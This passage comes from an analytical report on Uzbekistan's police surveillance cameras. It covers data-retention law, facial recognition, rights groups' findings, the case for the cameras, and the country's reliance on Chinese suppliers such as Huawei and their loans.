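The ministry says it uses this information only in proceedings over the offence. But no known public rule sets a deadline for the police to delete it, or to delete records of cars whose drivers did nothing wrong. Internet and mobile providers must store their customers' data for three months, according to Freedom House, but this rule doesn't require them to delete it afterwards.

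No known rule requires an officer to get a warrant before searching camera records for a face or a license plate. Police do need a prosecutor's warrant to intercept internet traffic, but in urgent cases they can start without one and inform the prosecutor within 24 hours. A prosecutor's warrant is a weaker check than a judge's order because a prosecutor's main job is to bring cases.

The government also oversees the handling of personal data. The 2019 text of the law, in an English version published by Ziraat Bank, made the State Personalization Center responsible for this. The center belongs to the Cabinet of Ministers, which also sets the required levels of security. Anyone who complained that the police had misused camera footage would be asking one part of the executive to investigate another, and Freedom House considers the courts an instrument of the executive too.

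A January 2026 law on artificial intelligence may offer more protection. Officials may not rely solely on an AI system's conclusions when they make legally significant decisions that affect people's rights, according to xs.uz's *Uzbekistan introduces penalties for unlawful processing of personal data using AI*. Unlawful processing of personal data with AI can bring a fine of up to 41.2 million soums (about $3,400) and confiscation of the equipment. The general principles for using AI are in the law on informatization, according to Gov.uz's *Liability Established for the Illegal Processing of Personal Data Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the police exemption in the personal data law doesn't obviously cover them.

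Two months later, after a nine-day trial, police traffic cameras began recognising unlicensed drivers by their faces. The system identifies them in real time and "automatically initiates legal action", according to Kun.uz's *Traffic cameras in Uzbekistan start identifying drivers without licenses online* (2026). The law seems to allow this if the software only opens a case, and an officer compares the pictures and a court weighs the evidence before anyone is punished. If a match leads to a penalty unless the driver objects, the practice is hard to reconcile with the law. It isn't clear from public accounts which of these happens. Face recognition also makes Tursunov's description out of date, since the system now handles more than photographs of vehicles.

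### Photos from schools and social media

According to Biometric Update, the 2022 national plan for police facial recognition called for adding social media photos to the database. At least in principle, a watchlist of wanted people covers a small part of the population, but social media photos could include anyone who has posted a picture of themselves or appears in a friend's. The police could then identify people in a crowd who weren't suspected of anything. It isn't publicly known whether the police carried out this part of the plan.

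A trial at schools in Tashkent also used facial recognition on children, and some parents objected. Pupils have less choice than people on the street because they can't stay away from school. The ordinary rules on personal data should apply to images a school collects, unlike those from police cameras, because a school isn't a law enforcement body. That may change once the school shares the images with the police.

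An alleged leak in 2026 of data on 15 million citizens involved a system separate from the camera network, so it isn't evidence that anyone broke into that network. It is still relevant to the decision to connect police cameras to dozens of government databases, because a stolen street photograph is much more useful to a blackmailer who also has the person's name, address and identity number.

### What rights groups have documented

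In its 2025 report on internet freedom, Freedom House gave Uzbekistan 29 points out of 100, where 100 is the most free. The country did worst on violations of users' rights, with 7 points out of 40. It received one point out of six for surveillance of internet activity and zero for the collection of user data by providers. Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries in 2026, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), and the 2025 score is the latest one known for Uzbekistan.

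This score covers the internet, and the index has no separate mark for street cameras, so it can't show whether Safe City has made the country less free. It is still relevant as evidence about the government that controls the cameras. Freedom House calls Uzbekistan an authoritarian state with no legal opposition parties, and says reforms since 2016 have improved some things.

The score reflects many prosecutions, including defamation or insult charges against more than 30,000 people in the first ten months of 2024. More than 200 of them reportedly went to prison. Only some of these cases concerned online speech, so the total isn't a count of political critics. Other cases are plainly political. In April 2025, for example, a court in Karakalpakstan, an autonomous republic in the west of the country, sentenced Rinat Uttambetov to two years and three months over a video he allegedly shared on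 Telegram during the 2022 protests there.

Human Rights Watch, an international group based in New York, has reported a similar pattern. According to its *World Report 2025* (2025), the authorities "intensified their crackdown on free speech" in 2024 and imprisoned critical bloggers on spurious charges. On 5 October 2026, a court convicted the blogger Sirojiddin Adilov of extortion and fraud and sentenced him to four years in prison, on charges that Human Rights Watch's *Blogger Jailed for Four Years in Uzbekistan* (2026) calls dubious. Uzbek Forum for Human Rights' *Mirziyoyev's Crackdown on Freedom of Expression Extends to Activists Abroad* (2026) describes a limited opening after the president took office that has gradually given way to tighter control.

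Where the state's evidence is known, most of it came from the internet. Uttambetov's case depended on a Telegram video, and another man from Karakalpakstan received three years of house arrest for posting an activist's speeches on TikTok. The police can find someone who posts under his own name without using street cameras. They also often confiscate phones and computers during arrests.

The state had other means of surveillance long before Safe City. The security service has monitored telecoms networks since 2006 with SORM, a Russian-designed interception system, and providers must install compatible equipment to get a licence. Freedom House's 2024 report also names Israeli and German companies as suppliers of surveillance tools. Amnesty International's 2017 report on Uzbekistan is about surveillance of communications. It provides useful history, but it was published the year the Safe City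 programme began, so it can't show how the police use the cameras installed since.

Uzbek Forum for Human Rights found in *Private Citizens Publicly Named and Shamed in the Name of "Beautification"* (2026) that a national campaign to improve the look of mahallas had led to arbitrary intrusion into private life. The ministry is also installing facial recognition cameras in mahallas, but nothing published connects them with this campaign. Freedom for Eurasia (2025) described "pervasive political repression involving surveillance and arbitrary detention" across Central Asia, but this is too general to be evidence about any particular camera system.

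No public evidence links Safe City cameras to a case against a critic, a protester or a religious believer, but such use might not become public. Police could use a face match to locate someone and never mention it in court, especially if the trial is closed. Outside researchers also have limited access. Human Rights Watch's Central Asia researcher applied for a visa twice in 2024, and the Foreign Ministry didn't answer either time.

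But rights groups have recorded the charges and evidence in many political cases in some detail. If prosecutors regularly relied on street cameras, a lawyer or a relative would probably have said so by now. Cameras most likely haven't been central to these prosecutions, though the police may have used them in ways that left no trace. Concern about future use is easier to support, because officials told the Tashkent city council in 2022 that facial recognition would help against unrest, and no known rule prevents the police from using it to identify everyone at a peaceful protest.

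### The case for the cameras

The strongest argument for the cameras is the harm they might prevent. Road accidents killed 91 people and injured 1,189 in Tashkent in 2024, and 720 accidents involved pedestrians, according to Tashkent Times. When police put AI cameras at ten pedestrian crossings, they recorded more than 1,700 drivers failing to give way in three days, or almost 60 a day at each crossing. Officers couldn't watch every crossing all day, and being hit by a car is a more serious harm than the loss of privacy from being photographed.

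But this is an argument for recording violations, and a camera can do that without keeping a history of everyone else's journeys. The police could delete law-abiding drivers' records within minutes and still fine a driver who didn't stop. They would then be unable to trace a stolen car or a kidnapper's route afterwards, which is a real drawback, though keeping records for a short, fixed period could reduce it.

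Supporters can also argue that cameras record the police. The national monitoring centre grades crime-prevention inspectors on six aspects of their work, which makes it harder for an officer to claim a patrol he never made. Traffic cameras also help drivers, who can view the pictures and video of an alleged offence and show them to a lawyer. This is better than a roadside argument decided by the officer's word. Automatic fines also give officers fewer chances to ask for bribes.

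Whether the cameras can act as a check on more serious police abuse depends on who controls the recordings. Much of the ill-treatment that Freedom House describes happened in detention, out of view of street cameras. People who film officials themselves have had trouble with the police. Elmurod Odilov said that police beat him when they caught him filming officials who were trying to recruit farmers into the military. In December 2024, police in Nukus, the capital of Karakalpakstan, detained a Russian documentary maker, his crew and a local journalist and seized their footage, according to Civicus Monitor. There is no publicly known case in which Safe City footage helped convict an officer of abuse. The cameras would be a much better check on the police if people could obtain video of their own arrests as easily as drivers can view their recorded speeding offences.

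## How much does Uzbekistan's policing depend on China's Digital Silk Road?

Uzbekistan's choice of suppliers matters because whoever builds and maintains a police camera system may be able to see its recordings. The country's dependence on China is well documented in telecoms, where Chinese state banks have agreed to lend more than $250 million for projects with Huawei as a contractor. Much less is known about the police cameras. Chinese, Russian and Belarusian manufacturers and Uzbek programmers have all supplied parts of the police systems, but nobody has published how much came from each.

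### How a surveillance export works

The Digital Silk Road is the part of China's Belt and Road Initiative that covers telecoms, data and surveillance technology. The Chinese government proposed an "Information Silk Road" in 2015, and President Xi Jinping coined the present name in 2017, according to China Brief. In *Digital Silk Road in Central Asia*, a volume from Harvard's Davis Center, Kassenova and Duprey (2021) describe it as a mixture of government announcements, state and private money, and business ambitions, and ask whether it is one strategy or a series of separate projects. Chinese telecoms companies were working in Central Asia years before the label existed, so a Huawei contract in Tashkent is not by itself evidence that Beijing planned it.

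In a typical export, a Chinese state bank provides an export credit, a loan that the borrower must spend on goods or services from the lender's country. A Chinese company then installs the equipment, trains local staff and makes repairs. Western and other developed countries agreed in 1978 to limit subsidies on such loans, but China never joined the agreement, as Sickell and Escobar explain in *Uzbekistan* (2025). A Chinese supplier can therefore offer cheap finance that its rivals may be unable to match.

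Dushanbe, the capital of neighbouring Tajikistan, bought its Safe City system with Chinese loans. The system cost $22 million, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $12.54 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project*. China Eximbank, a state bank that finances exports, provided $20.9 million in two loans in 2013, and the Tajik government paid the rest. The loans run for 20 years at 1.5 and 2 percent interest, with grace periods of 11 and nine years. Huawei installed 855 cameras at 75 crossroads, streets and squares. The plan also included a five-year warranty and training for Tajik specialists, the Tajik news agency Asia-Plus (2012) reported.

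The Tajik government expected traffic fines to repay the loans. By January 2015, about 15 months after the launch, the fines had brought in $4 million. At that rate they would cover the principal in six or seven years, though the income will probably fall as drivers learn where the cameras are.

The prices reported for Tashkent can also be checked against Dushanbe's system, which cost about $26,000 per camera. If the $300 million had paid only for Tashkent's 883 cameras, each would have cost about $340,000, more than ten times as much.

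According to The Diplomat, Kyrgyzstan's government, by contrast, turned down a $60 million Huawei project in March 2018, and that September it chose Vega, a Russian company, for a $34 million first phase of traffic cameras. But in 2019 CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned defence company, began installing facial recognition cameras and a police command centre in Bishkek, the capital, apparently free of charge, according to Cian Stryker's chapter in the volume by Kassenova and Duprey.

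Kazakhstan, the region's largest economy, has many more cameras than Uzbekistan. The mayor's office in Almaty counts at least 128,000 in the city, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. That is three times the number of "intelligent" cameras on Uzbekistan's national platform, although the Almaty figure may include simpler ones. Hikvision and Dahua, two partly state-owned Chinese manufacturers, supply much of the hardware. But police in eight regions use facial recognition software developed by a Kazakh company, Target AI. Presight, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, has won a contract to replace the traffic-monitoring system in the Kazakh capital.

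### Huawei's loans and networks in Uzbekistan

Accounts differ on when Huawei came to Uzbekistan. China Brief dates a first contract to 1997 and the company's entry into the country to 1999. Huawei describes itself as active in Uzbekistan for over 26 years in ICT Week's *List of exhibitors*, from a 2026 technology fair in Tashkent, which fits the 1999 date.

The 1997 date for the Huawei contract is doubtful and may be a slip for 2007. China Brief says the China Development Bank largely financed the contract and Huawei finished the work in 2008. But the bank made its first loan in Uzbekistan only in 2007, according to The Diplomat's *The Risks of China's Loans to Uzbekistan* (2024). AidData's *China Development Bank provides $15.5 million loan for the Uzbektelecom Telecommunication Network* describes what is probably the same project, with a January 2007 loan for an $18.3 million Huawei contract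 that was completed in September 2008.

China Brief also dates an $18 million deal to develop Uzbekistan's 5G network to 2011, years before there was a 5G standard. The money probably went to a much older technology. AidData's *China Development Bank loan to develop CDMA-450 mobile network* lists a 2012 loan that included $18.2 million for CDMA-450, an early mobile system suited to large rural areas. China Brief may have merged two statements in The Diplomat, one about an $18 million purchase from Huawei in 2011 and the other about Huawei's current 5G work. The China Development Bank's $40 million loan for 5G dates from 2019.

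Later loans were larger, but lenders did not always lend the full amount they announced. In 2014 the China Development Bank pledged $550 million to the state operator, Uzbektelecom, but ultimately lent $100 million for a mobile network with Huawei as the contractor, according to AidData's *CDB provides $100 million loan for telecommunications projects*.

In August 2021 China Eximbank agreed to lend $127.5 million towards a Huawei contract with another state-controlled operator. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $127.5 million loan for Telecommunication Equipment and Infrastructure Modernization*, the loan began with a memorandum that officials signed during Prime Minister Aripov's visit to Shenzhen in August 2019, and the bank had paid out about $64 million by the end of 2022. The Safe City agreement dates from the same summer, but no similar record linking an agreement to loan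 payments is publicly known for the Safe City joint venture.

Chinese lending has continued, with $500 million from China Eximbank for another telecoms project, according to Fergana's *Chinese Bank Grants Uzbekistan $500 Million for Telecommunications Project*. But Huawei's work doesn't always depend on Chinese banks. In 2022 Uzbektelecom's shareholders approved a €200 million loan from the Swiss bank Credit Suisse for a project with Huawei in the eastern regions, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbektelecom to take €200 million loan from Swiss bank* (2022).

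Police video may travel over these networks, which would make the police indirectly dependent on Huawei. But the Interior Ministry could use separate lines, and no public account describes the connections in detail.

### Who supplies the police now?

Huawei was still offering its products to the police in 2025. That July, managers and specialists from the Safe City Systems Development Center visited its Tashkent office, where Huawei demonstrated technology and made proposals, according to *The leadership and experts from the Center for the Development* (2025) by Uzbekistan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. On 24 July, Tashkent's public transport company signed a memorandum with Huawei on piloting photo and video traffic enforcement, according to UzDaily's *Toshshahartanskhizmat and Huawei Sign Cooperation Memorandum on Smart Transport in Tashkent* (2025). In December, the interior minister,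 Aziz Tashpulatov, and the head of Huawei Uzbekistan discussed public order, security at mass events and joint projects, according to the ministry's *The Ministry of Internal Affairs of the Republic of Uzbekistan and Huawei* (2025).

None of these accounts mentions a purchase, a price or a number of cameras. But companies also show new products to existing customers, so the meetings don't rule out that the Safe City platform already contains Huawei equipment.

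The ministry has also looked outside China. Its representatives discussed AI video surveillance with two Singapore companies, Polytron.AI and Vizzio Technologies, according to Dusmatova's *Strengthening international cooperation in public safety*. Russia's Urbantech Group tested two of its Azimuth 4 traffic cameras in Tashkent, delivered 20 more in 2023 and planned to send another 60 by the end of that year, according to the company's *Russian-made traffic enforcement units, Azimuth 4, will begin operation on the roads* (2023). Even if all 82 arrived, they would be about 1.5 percent of the country's traffic enforcement systems in 2026. The cameras linked to Maxvision's exposed server were a similarly small share.

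Kalkon, the software that police commanders use, is officially Uzbek work, although it may run on foreign servers or include foreign components.

The President of Uzbekistan's account of the 42,750 "intelligent" cameras does not mention who made them. No publicly known document shows that any of them are Huawei's. Chinese companies probably made a large share, but this is an inference from the fact that they sell cheap cameras worldwide and supply much of Kazakhstan's network.

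Stryker wrote in 2021 that Huawei had installed Tashkent's system and that Uzbekistan had decided to rely "entirely" on Chinese technology companies. One of his sources, an article in The Diplomat, doesn't say who installed the system. Whether or not Uzbekistan relied entirely on Chinese companies in 2021, the Russian cameras and Kalkon show that it doesn't now.

### Does China export authoritarian policing?

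China Brief argues that Beijing implicitly promotes its illiberal model of government when it exports smart cities. Good evidence of this in Uzbekistan would be Chinese courses that taught police whom to watch, watchlist categories copied from China, or Chinese advisers in police control rooms. In Ecuador, Chinese contractors worked alongside government officials in the command centre of the national surveillance network, according to Stryker. The public evidence for Uzbekistan consists of showroom visits, equipment proposals and general talk of training, none of which shows that Chinese companies or officials shaped decisions about whom to watch.

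Uzbekistan's government was also repressive long before it bought these cameras, and it used Russian technology to intercept communications. Police can misuse facial recognition without Chinese software, as a case in Kazakhstan shows. In June 2025, police at Almaty airport stopped the blogger Sanzhar Boqaev after Target AI's program identified him. He told RFE/RL that an officer showed him a database profile that labelled him a "civil activist". The Kazakh Interior Ministry said the system had confused him with someone else, but Boqaev said the profile named the ministry's anti-extremism department as the source of the entry.

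Huawei's sales could reflect its customers' incomes as well as their politics. *Watching Huawei's “Safe Cities”*, a 2019 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 73 agreements for Huawei's Safe City products across 52 countries. The count included memoranda, so it overstates the number of working systems. About 71 percent of the agreements were in countries that Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free", but income seemed to predict adoption as well as freedom did. Many governments may simply have bought what they could afford. Even so, cheap loans and ready-made systems let an authoritarian government watch more people than it otherwise could, whatever Beijing intends.

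Uzbek officials clearly wanted a system of this kind, since they launched Safe City before the Chinese agreement and also sought plans and investment from Western companies. It is less certain whether they chose freely among suppliers. Tender documents showing competing bids and prices would help settle this, but none are public.

PONARS Eurasia's *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Projects Expand in Eurasian Cities* exaggerates when it calls Huawei "basically the only available provider" of such technology in Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, since Kyrgyzstan has a contract with Vega and cameras from CEIEC. But cost limits what poorer governments can buy. Uzbekistan has a larger economy, and its mix of cameras suggests it has more choice. An export credit from a Chinese bank would limit that choice to Chinese suppliers.

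### Does dependence give China influence or access to data?

Stryker wrote that there was "little doubt" that the Chinese government possessed Uzbek personal data. He inferred this from the suppliers' ties to Beijing and cited as a precedent a 2018 report that China was routinely accessing confidential data from the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters. These are reasons for concern, but they don't show that any police data left Uzbekistan. Proof would require network records of transfers to China or an independent inspection that found a hidden connection. A contract giving a Chinese company remote access would show that the company could reach the data, but not that it had passed any to Beijing. No such evidence is public, but this is weak reassurance because no independent inspection of the police servers is publicly known either.

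Dependence on a supplier for repairs is easier to demonstrate. In February 2016, four months after Huawei finished construction in Dushanbe, Tajikistan's interior minister met its representatives in Beijing to discuss fixing technical shortcomings, according to Asia-Plus' *Tajik interior minister meets Huawei officials in Beijing* (2016). The system was probably still under warranty, so he may only have been requesting repairs his government had already paid for. Once a warranty ends, though, a company could charge more or delay the work if no one else can repair the system. Civic IDEA's *China's Growing Technological Impact in Central Asia* (2023) warns of "strong and regular dependence on China", and CSIS notes that high replacement costs may keep countries from switching suppliers.

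Uzbekistan seems less exposed to this than Tajikistan. The Ministry of Internal Affairs' own specialists inspect cameras in Andijan and fix faults, according to its *Center for Development “Safe City” Systems performed technical monitoring in Andijan region* (2026). Uzbekistan also has many suppliers, so losing one should affect only part of the network. But maintaining cameras is easier than replacing the software that stores and analyses their video. It is unclear whether the ministry could change that software without buying new cameras, because the maintenance contracts and technical specifications are not public. The ministry may also lack the staff, since the President of Uzbekistan's January 2026 account calls it crucial to train specialists who can install and manage video surveillance.

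The government is also finding technology partners outside China. In September 2026 the state telecoms operator announced an agreement to distribute Amazon's satellite internet service. The operator is starting a pilot with Japan's Toyota Tsusho, NTT Docomo Business and NEC to connect two data centres near Tashkent over a faster optical network, as Jalolova reported in *Uzbekistan Opens AI Data Centers and Signs Amazon Satellite Internet Deal* (2026). Its new data centres in Bukhara and Kokand offer government agencies computing power for video analysis and other uses, but it isn't publicly known whether the police use them.

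These deals give Uzbekistan more suppliers to choose from, but Huawei remains one of them. In March 2026, Huawei managers discussed AI computing and new data centres with Uzbekistan's digital technologies minister (Ministry of Digital Technologies, *Prospects for Cooperation with Huawei in the Field of Digital Infrastructure Discussed*, 2026). The company also plans smart city projects and an AI laboratory in the eastern region of Namangan (Ismailov, *Huawei plots smart city and AI projects in Uzbekistan's Namangan region*, 2025).
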